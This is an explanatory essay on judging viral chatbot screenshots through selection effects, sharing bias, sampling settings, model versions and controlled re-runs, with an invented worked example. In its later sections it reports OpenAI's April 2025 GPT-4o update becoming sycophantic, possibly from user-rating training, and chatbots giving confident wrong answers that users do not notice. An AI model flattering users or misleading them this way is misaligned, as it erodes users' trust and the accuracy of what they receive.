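In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), Gwern made a rough count of this kind for an illustration produced with the image generator Midjourney. Choosing the best of four images in each of 5 to 10 rounds contributed up to 20 bits, and the wording of the prompt contributed up to about 20 more. These are upper limits because a person's choices are partly predictable. Even so, 20 bits corresponds to choosing one option in about a million, and Gwern would have looked at no more than 40 images, so repeated selection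 can have a much larger effect than a reader would expect from the number of images.

### Loom and branching conversations

Loom, janus's branching tool, makes repeated selection easy. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* describes how the user decides how many completions to generate. The user can also return to an earlier point and follow a different branch. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explains the idea behind such interfaces, which is to treat a language model as a generator of many possible stories.

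In practice, janus generated anywhere from fewer than five to more than 100 completions at each point, and usually reached the next choice within a paragraph. The largest of the resulting trees had about 10,000 pages and its longest branch had about 300, so someone who read only that branch would see about 3 per cent of the tree.

Selection on this scale can amount to authorship. janus once posted an essay that a base model had written in Loom, with only occasional small edits, and told readers that the content was still very much due to janus. A reader who took the essay's ideas as the model's spontaneous views would have been mistaken.

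In a more modest case, a user has a 12-turn conversation and picks the best of five replies at every turn. The user reads 60 replies, and the finished conversation is one of 5^12, or about 244 million, possible paths. Specifying one path among that many takes just under 28 bits.

The figure of 244 million is an upper limit on how much the user's choices can distort the result. The chance that at least one of five replies has some property is at most five times the chance that a single reply has it. Picking the best of five can therefore make a given kind of reply at most five times as likely at each turn, and a given kind of 12-turn conversation at most 5^12 times as likely.

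The actual distortion is usually far smaller, but it can still be enormous. Suppose a user wants a 12-reply conversation to keep drifting towards despair, and each reply has an even chance of moving it that way. Without selection, all 12 replies do so in one conversation out of 4,096 on average. If the user can choose from five replies at each turn, the chance rises to (1 − 0.5^5)^12, or 68 per cent. Using the same 60 replies to produce five complete conversations and keeping the best would give a chance of only about 0.1 per cent. Branching is more effective because the user can replace an unwanted reply without starting the conversation again.

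The figure doesn't mean that the user examined 244 million conversations or found the most extreme one, or that the behavior is that rare. Chat models often give nearly identical answers to a plain question, and if the five replies at each turn were that similar, choosing among them made little difference. janus preferred base models partly because their completions vary more. If the user always picked the reply with the best grammar, there is no strong reason to think that those choices produced the despair.

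Loom can save the whole tree as a file, so a user can publish the rejected branches along with the finished text. An ordinary screenshot of a branched conversation looks like a single exchange with no branches.

### The New York Times and its "tens of thousands of attempts"

The number of attempts behind a set of transcripts has become an issue in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging among other things that OpenAI's models could reproduce its articles word for word. Its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) supports this allegation with "scores of examples" in an attachment, Exhibit J.

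OpenAI first responded in a blog post suggesting that the newspaper had either instructed the model to repeat articles or picked its examples from many attempts (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*). In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts. It also accused the newspaper of using "deceptive prompts", as The Verge reported in *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. A lawyer for the Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying, but didn't say how many attempts it had made.

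In March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Two years after OpenAI had given a figure for the newspaper's attempts, it evidently still didn't have the full record of them.

Meanwhile, the case had produced evidence about ordinary use. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, and the district judge upheld the order, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in them, or 1.2 per million conversations. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers' experts found similar rates and that the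 longest passages identified were 29 and 43 words long.

Persistence alone can't explain Exhibit J if that rate applies. At 1.2 per million, 30,000 ordinary conversations would have less than a 4 per cent chance of producing an example. If we guess that "tens of thousands" of attempts means 30,000 and "scores" of examples means 100, the Times succeeded about once in 300 attempts, nearly 3,000 times the ordinary rate. Either the prompts made copying far more likely, perhaps by including part of the article, or the Times tested the models at a time when they copied more often.

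The second possibility is real because OpenAI later added a filter to block such copying. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers also dispute how the sample of 20 million came about. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times, alleged that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them.

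How much the number of attempts matters depends on what the newspaper is trying to prove. A model that had not memorized an article would be extremely unlikely to produce several hundred consecutive words of it by luck, even in a million tries. A long match is therefore strong evidence of memorization however many attempts it took, provided that the prompt didn't supply the matching words. But Exhibit J can't show that ChatGPT's users often receive articles this way. The 20 million conversations are much better evidence on that question, despite the disagreement about them.

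*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had not yet ruled on summary judgment at the start of November 2026. The figure of tens of thousands remains OpenAI's allegation.

### Counting the tries behind the invented screenshot

In the invented example, the checker asks the poster how many times they had tried before taking the screenshot. The poster says they asked once, and that the chatbot had proofread another poem the week before without any remark about itself. That earlier chat is still in the poster's history, though the poster may have deleted others. In the later tests from the same account, three of ten replies included the remark. If the true rate is anywhere near that, two tries would give about an even chance of seeing it, so the checker need not suppose that the poster asked sixty times. The checker would have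 more reason to doubt the poster's answer if the remark had appeared once in 300 tests.

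## Allowing for which conversations get shared and spread

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once and honestly posts the reply can still give thousands of people a false idea of how the chatbot behaves. Users mostly share replies they find funny, alarming or touching, and the people who see those posts pass on the most striking ones. The result is similar to one person asking many times and posting only the most striking reply, because the public sees a small selection from all users' conversations.

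### Littlewood's law

According to Littlewood's law, named after a Cambridge mathematician, an ordinary person should expect a miracle about once a month. The usual derivation counts a one-in-a-million event as a miracle. Someone who notices one thing every second for eight hours a day will notice a million things in about 35 days, so one of them should be a miracle.

In *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, Gwern argues that news outlets could fill their pages with accurate reports of flukes. Among eight billion people, something with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to any given person in a month will happen to about eight of them every month. We can learn something about a village of 100 people from ten stories of bad behavior there, but Gwern argues that we learn essentially nothing about people in general from ten such stories drawn from the whole world.

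The essay argues from examples and doesn't measure what audiences pass on. Its argument also fits chatbots imperfectly. A bizarre crime may reveal nothing about anyone but the criminal, because people differ from one another. But millions of chatbot users talk to the same few models, so a bizarre reply could be the first sign of a fault that affects all of those users. It could also be a fluke, and we can't tell which from a single post.

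### How often a rare reply appears

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). If we round this down to 2.5 billion and assume one reply to each message, a reply that occurs once in ten million appears

2,500,000,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) = 250 times a day

That is probably too low for today. The message count dates from when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than one billion. Other chatbots add to the total.

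A person who sends 20 messages a day would wait about 1,400 years, on average, to get a one-in-ten-million reply. But if one in 100 of the people who get such a reply posts it, the public will see about 900 examples a year, each from someone who got the reply without asking repeatedly.

Sharing and spreading can then make the reply look common. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds among the replies people see = odds in use × sharing ratio × spreading ratio

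The sharing ratio is how many times more likely users are to post a strange reply than an ordinary one. The spreading ratio is how many times more views a post of a strange reply gets than a post of an ordinary one. Suppose both are 1,000, which is a guess. If a model gives one strange reply for every ten million ordinary ones, strange replies would then get one view for every ten views of ordinary replies, or about one in every 11 views of shared replies.

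The number of separate posts is more informative than any single post. If the strange reply appeared once in 1,000 messages instead of once in ten million, ChatGPT would produce it 2.5 million times a day, and at the same sharing rate users would post it 25,000 times a day. A checker can search for other people who report the same thing. If a behavior supposedly affects everyone but only three people have posted it, it is probably rare or too dull for most people to post.

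A large number of posts is harder to interpret, because once a behavior is famous, people repeatedly try to elicit it or fake it. Gwern also points out that people can copy a story and remove signs of its source, so that one real incident sounds like dozens. The best evidence is posts from before the behavior became famous, especially if they come from unconnected people.

### Shared and logged conversations compared

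Researchers can look for the effect of sharing by comparing conversations that users chose to publish with conversations that a service logged automatically. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public share links on five services: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They compared this collection, ShareChat, with earlier ones, including WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people try out different models. The toxicity figures come from OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic filter for offensive or harmful content.

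| Collection | How it gathered conversations | Average turns | User messages flagged as toxic | Model replies flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | Public share links | 4.62 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| WildChat | Logs, with consent | 1.61 | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Logs, with consent | 2.02 | 3.08% | 4.12% |

The shared conversations in ShareChat are much longer on average than those in WildChat, though a few very long ones raise the average. The median is two turns in ShareChat and one in WildChat.

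Sharing could favor long conversations even if users didn't care about length, because each extra reply is another chance of something worth posting. Suppose that a conversation's chance of being shared is proportional to its length, and that 90 per cent of conversations have one turn and 10 per cent have ten. The average is 1.9 turns, but among the shared conversations it would be

(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 10²) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 5.7

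The lower toxicity suggests that users hold back embarrassing chats as well as dull ones. A person who gets an outrageous reply to an obscene request can't share the whole chat without showing the request. Yan and colleagues likewise think that users probably choose to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. Public links may therefore underrepresent some of the worst things chatbots write, because users are ashamed of their own part in those chats or find it too private to share.

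But the contrast with WildChat is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The shared conversations had almost the same proportion of flagged user messages as LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is also a collection of logs. WildChat may be the unusual one, perhaps because a free service that removed users' identities attracted people with requests they wouldn't make from their own accounts. Its users also knew that their chats would become public, so even logs don't perfectly reflect private use.

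The mix of services can't explain the gap. Shared ChatGPT conversations alone average 5.28 turns, and the filter flagged 2.8 per cent of their user messages. But the figures do vary by service. Shared Perplexity conversations average 1.41 turns, fewer than the logged conversations in WildChat, and the proportion of user messages flagged ranges from 1.3 per cent on Perplexity to 4.0 per cent on Grok.

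The collections also come from different periods. WildChat's toxicity figure is from its original release, which covers chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its turn count is from a later release three times as large. The shared ChatGPT links run to August 2025, and by then the models and people's habits had changed.

Yan and colleagues found the links by searching the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. A link that someone sent privately to a friend probably never reached the archive. ShareChat therefore reflects both what users shared and what the archive happened to save, and it excludes conversations that people posted only as screenshots.

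The Washington Post published an analysis of about 47,000 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2025. In a commentary reproduced in beSpacific's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much*, the lawyer Stephen Embry concluded from it that "people are talking too much and getting wrong advice". The conversations can show that some people reveal a great deal to ChatGPT and receive bad advice, but not how many users do, because everyone in the collection had created a share link. A random sample of 47,000 conversations would measure any percentage to within about half a point, but collecting more shared chats doesn't reduce the bias that comes from including only shared ones.

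### Failures that nobody posts

Users don't share mistakes they don't notice. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model assess 100,000 English WildChat conversations, after excluding explicit and adversarial ones. The model flagged some kind of failure in 63 per cent of them, and in 79 per cent of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one common pattern, the user accepted a confident wrong answer.

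Silence doesn't prove that the user was fooled, because many users simply left, perhaps because they had noticed the mistake and given up. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, the proportion of failures without an overt reaction fell to 50 per cent. The chatbots also ran on older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the users' messages to newer models, those models failed far less often, but most of their failures would still have been hard to spot from the user's reaction.

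A collection of viral failures will therefore overrepresent spectacular failures relative to less noticeable ones. Someone who learned about chatbots from screenshots might worry about a model that says it is afraid but never think to check the date it gave for a battle.

### A popular impression and a measured rate

People who confide in chatbots get a lot of attention online. In 2025 Marc Zao-Sanders ranked the uses of generative AI in Harvard Business Review and put therapy and companionship first. Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes the ranking's description of its evidence as "sourced primarily from Reddit forums". People post on forums about what they find remarkable, so this is close to a ranking of the uses people like to discuss.

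*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a representative sample of conversations from OpenAI's records. A language model sorted each user message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read the messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages.

That figure is a share of messages, and the share of users who discuss their feelings could be far higher. If a third of users did so in 6 per cent of their messages and the rest never did, the total would be 2 per cent. Gizmodo contrasts the low figure with a Common Sense Media survey in which about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Both results can be right, particularly because Chatterji and colleagues left out minors. Even 1.9 per cent of 2.6 billion daily messages is about 49 million.

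People seem to share writing tasks less often than other uses of ChatGPT. In the same study, writing, which includes editing and translation, made up about 28 per cent of all ChatGPT messages, but it made up only 10 or 11 per cent of those in the shared ChatGPT conversations that Yan and colleagues collected. The gap is approximate because the two teams used different models to sort the messages and ShareChat has a large category for messages that didn't fit elsewhere. We would still expect a gap, since few people publish an email they asked a chatbot to polish.

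These rates describe what users asked about. To find out how often a chatbot professes fear, researchers would have to classify its replies in the same way, and usually only the company has a representative sample of them.

### When viral cases deserve attention

A serious fault matters even when it is rare. If one reply in ten million encouraged a suicidal person to act, that would be 250 people a day at the volume used above. The overall rate can also hide a much higher one for a particular group. Suppose one message in a million comes from someone in acute crisis, and the chatbot mishandles one in ten of these. The overall rate is again one in ten million, but the people who most need a good answer get a dangerous one 10 per cent of the time. We need the rate to judge whether a reply is typical of the model, but its harm depends on how many people it affects and how badly.

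User reports can also reveal faults that a company's own measurements missed, as they did when OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

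The trial drew on ordinary use, so it didn't have the bias of a collection of screenshots. But it measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and suspects that these made the model more agreeable. Even an accurate rate from unselected traffic can fail to reveal a fault if it measures the wrong thing.

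After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching usage and internal signals, including user feedback, before it concluded that something was wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". By then the problem was a big public story, and Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI doesn't separate the influence of public posts from its internal signals, so we can't tell whether it would have acted as quickly without the posts. Its two accounts confirm that the model had become noticeably more flattering, but they don't give the share of replies that were sycophantic or show that the most extreme screenshots were typical.

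Complaints and measurements can work together, as they did after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its replies asked colleagues to include those words in their investigation. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes the explanation "because ovens are filthy little goblins" as one of the examples users reported.

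The 175 per cent is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common the word "goblin" was. If one reply in 10,000 had contained the word before the launch, about one in 3,600 would have contained it afterwards, and hardly any individual user could have detected the change. OpenAI didn't find the level especially alarming at the time, but it investigated again when users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. The users' posts helped OpenAI decide what to count, though they couldn't establish the rate.

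### The posts that didn't spread in the invented example

In the invented example, the checker searches X for other strange remarks the same chatbot has made about itself. Nobody else seems to have posted about a fear of being replaced. But 14 people have posted proofreading replies in which the chatbot claimed to have a bad knee, a dislike of coriander or a difficult sister, and the five who answer the checker's questions all say the detail was true of themselves. These replies support the earlier finding that the chatbot sometimes mistakes facts about the user for facts about itself. Thousands of people shared the post that looked like a confession, but none of the posts that would help explain it had more than a few dozen views.

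## Recording the model version and sampling settings

A checker may send the whole conversation behind a transcript, including any hidden context, to the same chatbot a month later and not get the strange remark again. This may be due to chance, but the company may also have changed the model, or the checker's sampling settings may differ from the poster's. To rule out the last two, the checker needs to know which version of the model wrote the original reply and which sampling settings were used. Posters rarely record these details, and the app may never have shown them.

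### Temperature, top-p and reasoning effort

Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature controls how strongly this conversion favors the higher scores. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T):

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

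If two options have scores that differ by 2, then at a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring option is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the gap between the scores, and the probabilities become about 98% and 2%. At 1.5, they are about 79% and 21%.

Temperature has a larger proportional effect on rarer options. The last column of the table is for the made-up model from earlier, which has just finished correcting a text. At a temperature of 1, the model stops there 98 times in 100 and adds a sentence starting with "I" the other two times.

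| Temperature | Split when scores differ by 2 | How often the model adds the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 to 2 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 88 to 12 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 79 to 21 | 7% |

A developer who raised the temperature to 1.5 would see the extra sentence about three and a half times as often as one who left it at 1. At 0.5, the sentence would appear in about one of every 2,400 replies.

Before drawing a token, software that uses top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, the model in the example would always stop after the correction, because stopping alone accounts for 98 per cent of the probability.

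Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning a model generates before its visible answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists seven levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Changing the effort level can change the answer even if the sampling settings are identical.

### Which settings developers can still choose

Developers could set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 2 for many older OpenAI models. Most of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow this.

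| Model | Can a developer change the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No, developers should leave it out |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and the third from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that requests on Amazon's cloud service must either use a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99 or omit both settings. The restriction goes back at least to GPT-5. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, one developer posted the error message they got for a temperature of 0.2, and another complained that being a "reasoning" model didn't justify removing the setting.

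Users can't change GPT-6 Astra's temperature through the API, so if two of them get different replies, a checker can rule out a changed temperature as the cause. Someone who claims to have run GPT-6 Astra at a temperature of 0 must be wrong about either the model or the setting.

Reasoning effort is now the more important setting to record, because developers can change it and the defaults differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. Anthropic warns that a developer who switches between them without setting the effort will get different costs, speeds and results, with no error message. OpenAI also lets developers change the effort partway through a conversation, so a good log records the level for each reply.

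Even a complete log may not let another person restore the reasoning from earlier turns. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If a reader sends the poster's log from an unrelated account, Anthropic's API drops those blocks and processes the rest. The reader gets a normal reply and may not realize that the model lacked reasoning it had in the original conversation.

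Chatbot apps disclose less about their settings than APIs do. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial chatbots and their APIs don't generally disclose how they choose tokens. If an app user reports a temperature, it is worth asking where the number came from, because the chatbot itself is a poor source for it.

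### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies

At a temperature of 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score every time. The same context should then always produce the same reply, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment that shows how large the variation can be.

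The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

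The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can get different replies because of changes in batch size, rather than because the many processors inside an AI chip finish in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply then builds on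 different text. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although none of their text leaks into it.

To fix this, the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stays the same for every batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller Qwen model, the fix increased the time to generate 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42. Only whoever runs the server can apply the fix, and a different chip or software version may still change the result.

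Rounding is unlikely to explain a dramatic screenshot. It can make a model name the city instead of the borough, but it can't make it choose a token that it scores far below another. A checker has more reason to worry that a temperature of 0 hides rare behavior. A model that adds a sentence in 2 per cent of replies at a temperature of 1 would never add it at 0, however often the checker asked. A test at 0 could cast doubt on a genuine reply from an app that uses a higher setting.

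OpenAI used to offer another way to repeat a reply. Developers could send a number called a seed, and sending the same seed again was meant to reproduce the same random choices. Each response included a "fingerprint" of the server's configuration, so developers could see when the configuration had changed. OpenAI never guaranteed identical results and now marks both features as deprecated. Therefore, outsiders testing a closed model, one they can use only through the company's service, can't count on getting the same words again, but they can still compare how often a kind of reply appears.

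### One name, several models

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name. OpenAI released three snapshots of GPT-4o between May and November 2024, so the label "GPT-4o" doesn't identify which one wrote a response. Snapshots of the same model can perform very differently. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which models had to decide whether numbers were prime. Performance differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

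Some model names are aliases. OpenAI sends a request for "gpt-5.6" to the model "gpt-5.6-sol", so two logs with different names may come from the same model. An alias can also later refer to a newer snapshot, so the full dated name is the safest to record.

Dated names aren't always available. OpenAI's reference page lists them for models up to GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the undated name as the model's default snapshot, so someone who tests GPT-6 Astra can record only the undated name and the date of the test. If the model's behavior changes later, the name won't show whether OpenAI changed the model.

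A company may also pass a request to a different model from the one the user chose. In *Day 0 Support*, LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to many AI services, relays Anthropic's description of how this worked when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. When Anthropic's systems flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This happened in under 5 per cent of sessions, but the share must be much higher among transcripts that people post as evidence of dangerous advice, since those are often about hacking or disease. A reader who treats such a reply as typical of Fable 5 could be judging the wrong model.

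With Fable 5.2, API developers can choose whether another model retries a request that Anthropic's safety systems have declined. A log is therefore more useful if it includes both the model name the developer requested and the one returned with the reply.

The model version is harder to identify in an app. Michaelov and colleagues point out that changes to ChatGPT don't always reach all users at once, and that OpenAI has not always announced them. Two people can therefore pick the same name from the menu on the same day and get different versions. A user in one of OpenAI's small pre-release trials might also post a reply that nobody else can reproduce.

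Professional chatbot testers have the same difficulty. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, audits chatbots by checking whether they repeat false claims in the news. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks or months later will probably get different results, because companies adjust their models and chatbots begin to cite articles debunking the claims. Results can also depend on the user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations.

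This variation means that a later test can't confirm the audits, though NewsGuard rightly argues that it doesn't mean they were flawed. NewsGuard also reports only combined results without naming individual chatbots, so outsiders can't match a result to a model version. On request, it gives researchers newer false claims and prompts, which they can use to test for the same weakness but not to check the original figures.

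### Retirement

Companies eventually stop offering old models, and outsiders can then no longer test transcripts from those models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models in its API and three months for specialized variants. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it may shorten any of these periods because of safety or compliance concerns.

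OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and its reasoning model o3 on 11 December 2026. GPT-5's dated snapshot is from 7 August 2025, so it will have been available for about 16 months. The remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this on 14 October 2026, only three months ahead, and gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list of retirements.

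Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It has also promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could in principle run an old model again to check a disputed transcript. An outsider could do so only if Anthropic restored access. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retirement limits research.

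Anyone who wants to test a transcript should first look up the model's retirement date. After 11 December, for example, most people will no longer be able to gather new evidence about a GPT-5 screenshot.

### What downloadable weights add

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. Michaelov and colleagues call a model open-weight if the developer also supplies the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and enough information and code to run the model on any input. A downloaded copy doesn't change, and no company can withdraw it. The user also controls the system prompt and sampling settings, and can leave out the filters and search tools that an app adds.

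Michaelov and colleagues set out which research goals each kind of model can support. The table puts their conclusions in plain terms.

| What the researcher wants to establish | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do this | Yes | Yes |
| How a model behaves on given inputs | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| How two models differ | Only if, in addition, their behavior can be separated from that of the apps around them | Yes |
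| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its output | Only if, in addition, the company provides information such as token probabilities | Yes |
| Why it does so, judging from its internal workings | No | Sometimes |

Apart from its first row, the table sets a stricter standard than a person needs for checking a screenshot. A rate measured on Monday is still decent evidence about the rate on Tuesday if nothing suggests that the company has changed the model, although Michaelov and colleagues argue that findings about a closed model reliably apply only to the particular runs that produced them. They recommend recording the approximate version and the date, which can at least show when not to expect the same behavior.

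With open weights, a person can also avoid a lot of sampling by giving the model the conversation up to the strange remark and calculating the probability of each token in the remark. For the proofreading model in the earlier example, this would show the 2 per cent chance of a sentence starting with "I". The calculation is harder for a model that reasons before replying, because the probability also depends on the reasoning, which varies from run to run.

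OpenAI's API can return the log probabilities of some tokens. In one example on its reference page, a reply to "Hello!" begins with "Hello", which has a log probability of −0.317, or a probability of 73 per cent, while "Hi" has 27 per cent. The API lists at most 20 tokens at each position, so a rare token may be missing. For GPT-6 models, it returns the list only when reasoning is switched off.

The name of an open model isn't enough to reproduce a result. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording the model's source and download date, keeping a copy if possible, and reporting the software, hardware and code. The report should also include the sampling settings and whether the weights were quantized, which means stored with fewer digits to save memory. Even then, the Qwen experiment shows that wording can vary at a temperature of 0 unless the software keeps its calculations the same for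 every batch size.

People without a powerful computer can pay a hosting company to run an open model. Since the user can't inspect the server, this seems to solve the problem of changing versions only if the host states exactly which file it runs and whether it has quantized the model. Michaelov and colleagues consider hosting enough by itself.

An open model can't substitute for a closed one in testing a claim about the closed one. If a downloaded model professes fear after proofreading a poem, that shows a language model can make such a remark, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT did, because ChatGPT has different weights and different text around the conversation. If the open model didn't make the remark, that would be equally weak evidence against a ChatGPT screenshot. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers who want to know how AI products affect people should generally study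 the products people use, even though most of those are closed.

### The model and settings behind the invented screenshot

In the invented example, the chat in the screenshot took place on a Tuesday. The company's release notes list an update to the app's model that Thursday, and the poster ran the ten repeats from the same account the following Monday. The three remarks in ten replies therefore came from the newer version, and the older version's rate may have been higher or lower. The app shows only the product's name, and the company doesn't disclose the temperature the app uses. But the API still offers the older version under a dated name until the end of the month. A reader sends that version the poem with the published system prompt and the memory note, leaves the temperature at its default and writes down the reasoning effort. The reply ends with a remark about being replaced, so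 the older version can produce such remarks too, though one reply doesn't show how often.

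## Re-running the conversation and estimating a rate

A single retry can't show that a screenshot is fake, though people who doubt one often paste its question into the same chatbot and call the screenshot a fake when they get an ordinary answer. If the strange remark appears in 5 per cent of replies, on average 19 of every 20 people who try this will get an ordinary answer. Anyone who wants to know how often the remark appears has to run the conversation many times and count.

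### The procedure

The tester needs the conversation, any hidden context the poster could recover, and the model version that produced it. The easiest method is a short script that calls the API. Opening new chats in an app achieves much the same thing but takes longer.

1. Define the behavior before generating anything. "The chatbot says something creepy" is too loose, because almost any large batch of replies will contain something that fits. "The chatbot attributes to itself a fear of being replaced or shut down" is much better. The tester should also decide in advance whether borderline remarks count, such as "I'd miss these chats".
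2. Replay the conversation. This means sending the recorded messages exactly as they stand, typing errors included, up to the point just before the disputed reply, and having the model write that reply again.
3. Choose the number of samples in advance. Someone who compares two conditions and keeps adding samples until the difference looks convincing will too often get one by chance.
4. Vary the wording. If the remark appears only with the original phrasing, the claim has to be about that phrasing.
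5. Add a control prompt that matches the original except for the suspected cause.
6. Mix the replies from all the conditions, remove anything that identifies the condition, and have someone else score them. A scorer who knows which replies had a suspicious memory behind them may read the borderline ones as hits.

The count excludes the reply in the screenshot, because that reply prompted the test and would be there whatever the rate was. If the behavior doesn't appear in any of twenty new runs, the result is 0 of 20, not 1 of 21.

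### Fixed openings and whole conversations

A replay measures how often the remark appears given everything that came before it, including the model's own earlier replies. Those were samples too, and they may have been unusual. Take a long conversation in which the chatbot's third reply turned gloomy. Say that this happens in 5 per cent of runs, and that a remark about fear then follows 40 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent otherwise. A replay from just before the remark gives a rate of 40 per cent. Starting again from the user's first message gives

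0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 per cent. Both figures are right. The higher one describes the model once the conversation has gone gloomy, and the lower one describes how often that opening leads to the remark. A tester with time to spare can replay from several points, each a turn earlier than the last. A sharp fall in the rate between two starting points shows which turn made the remark likely.

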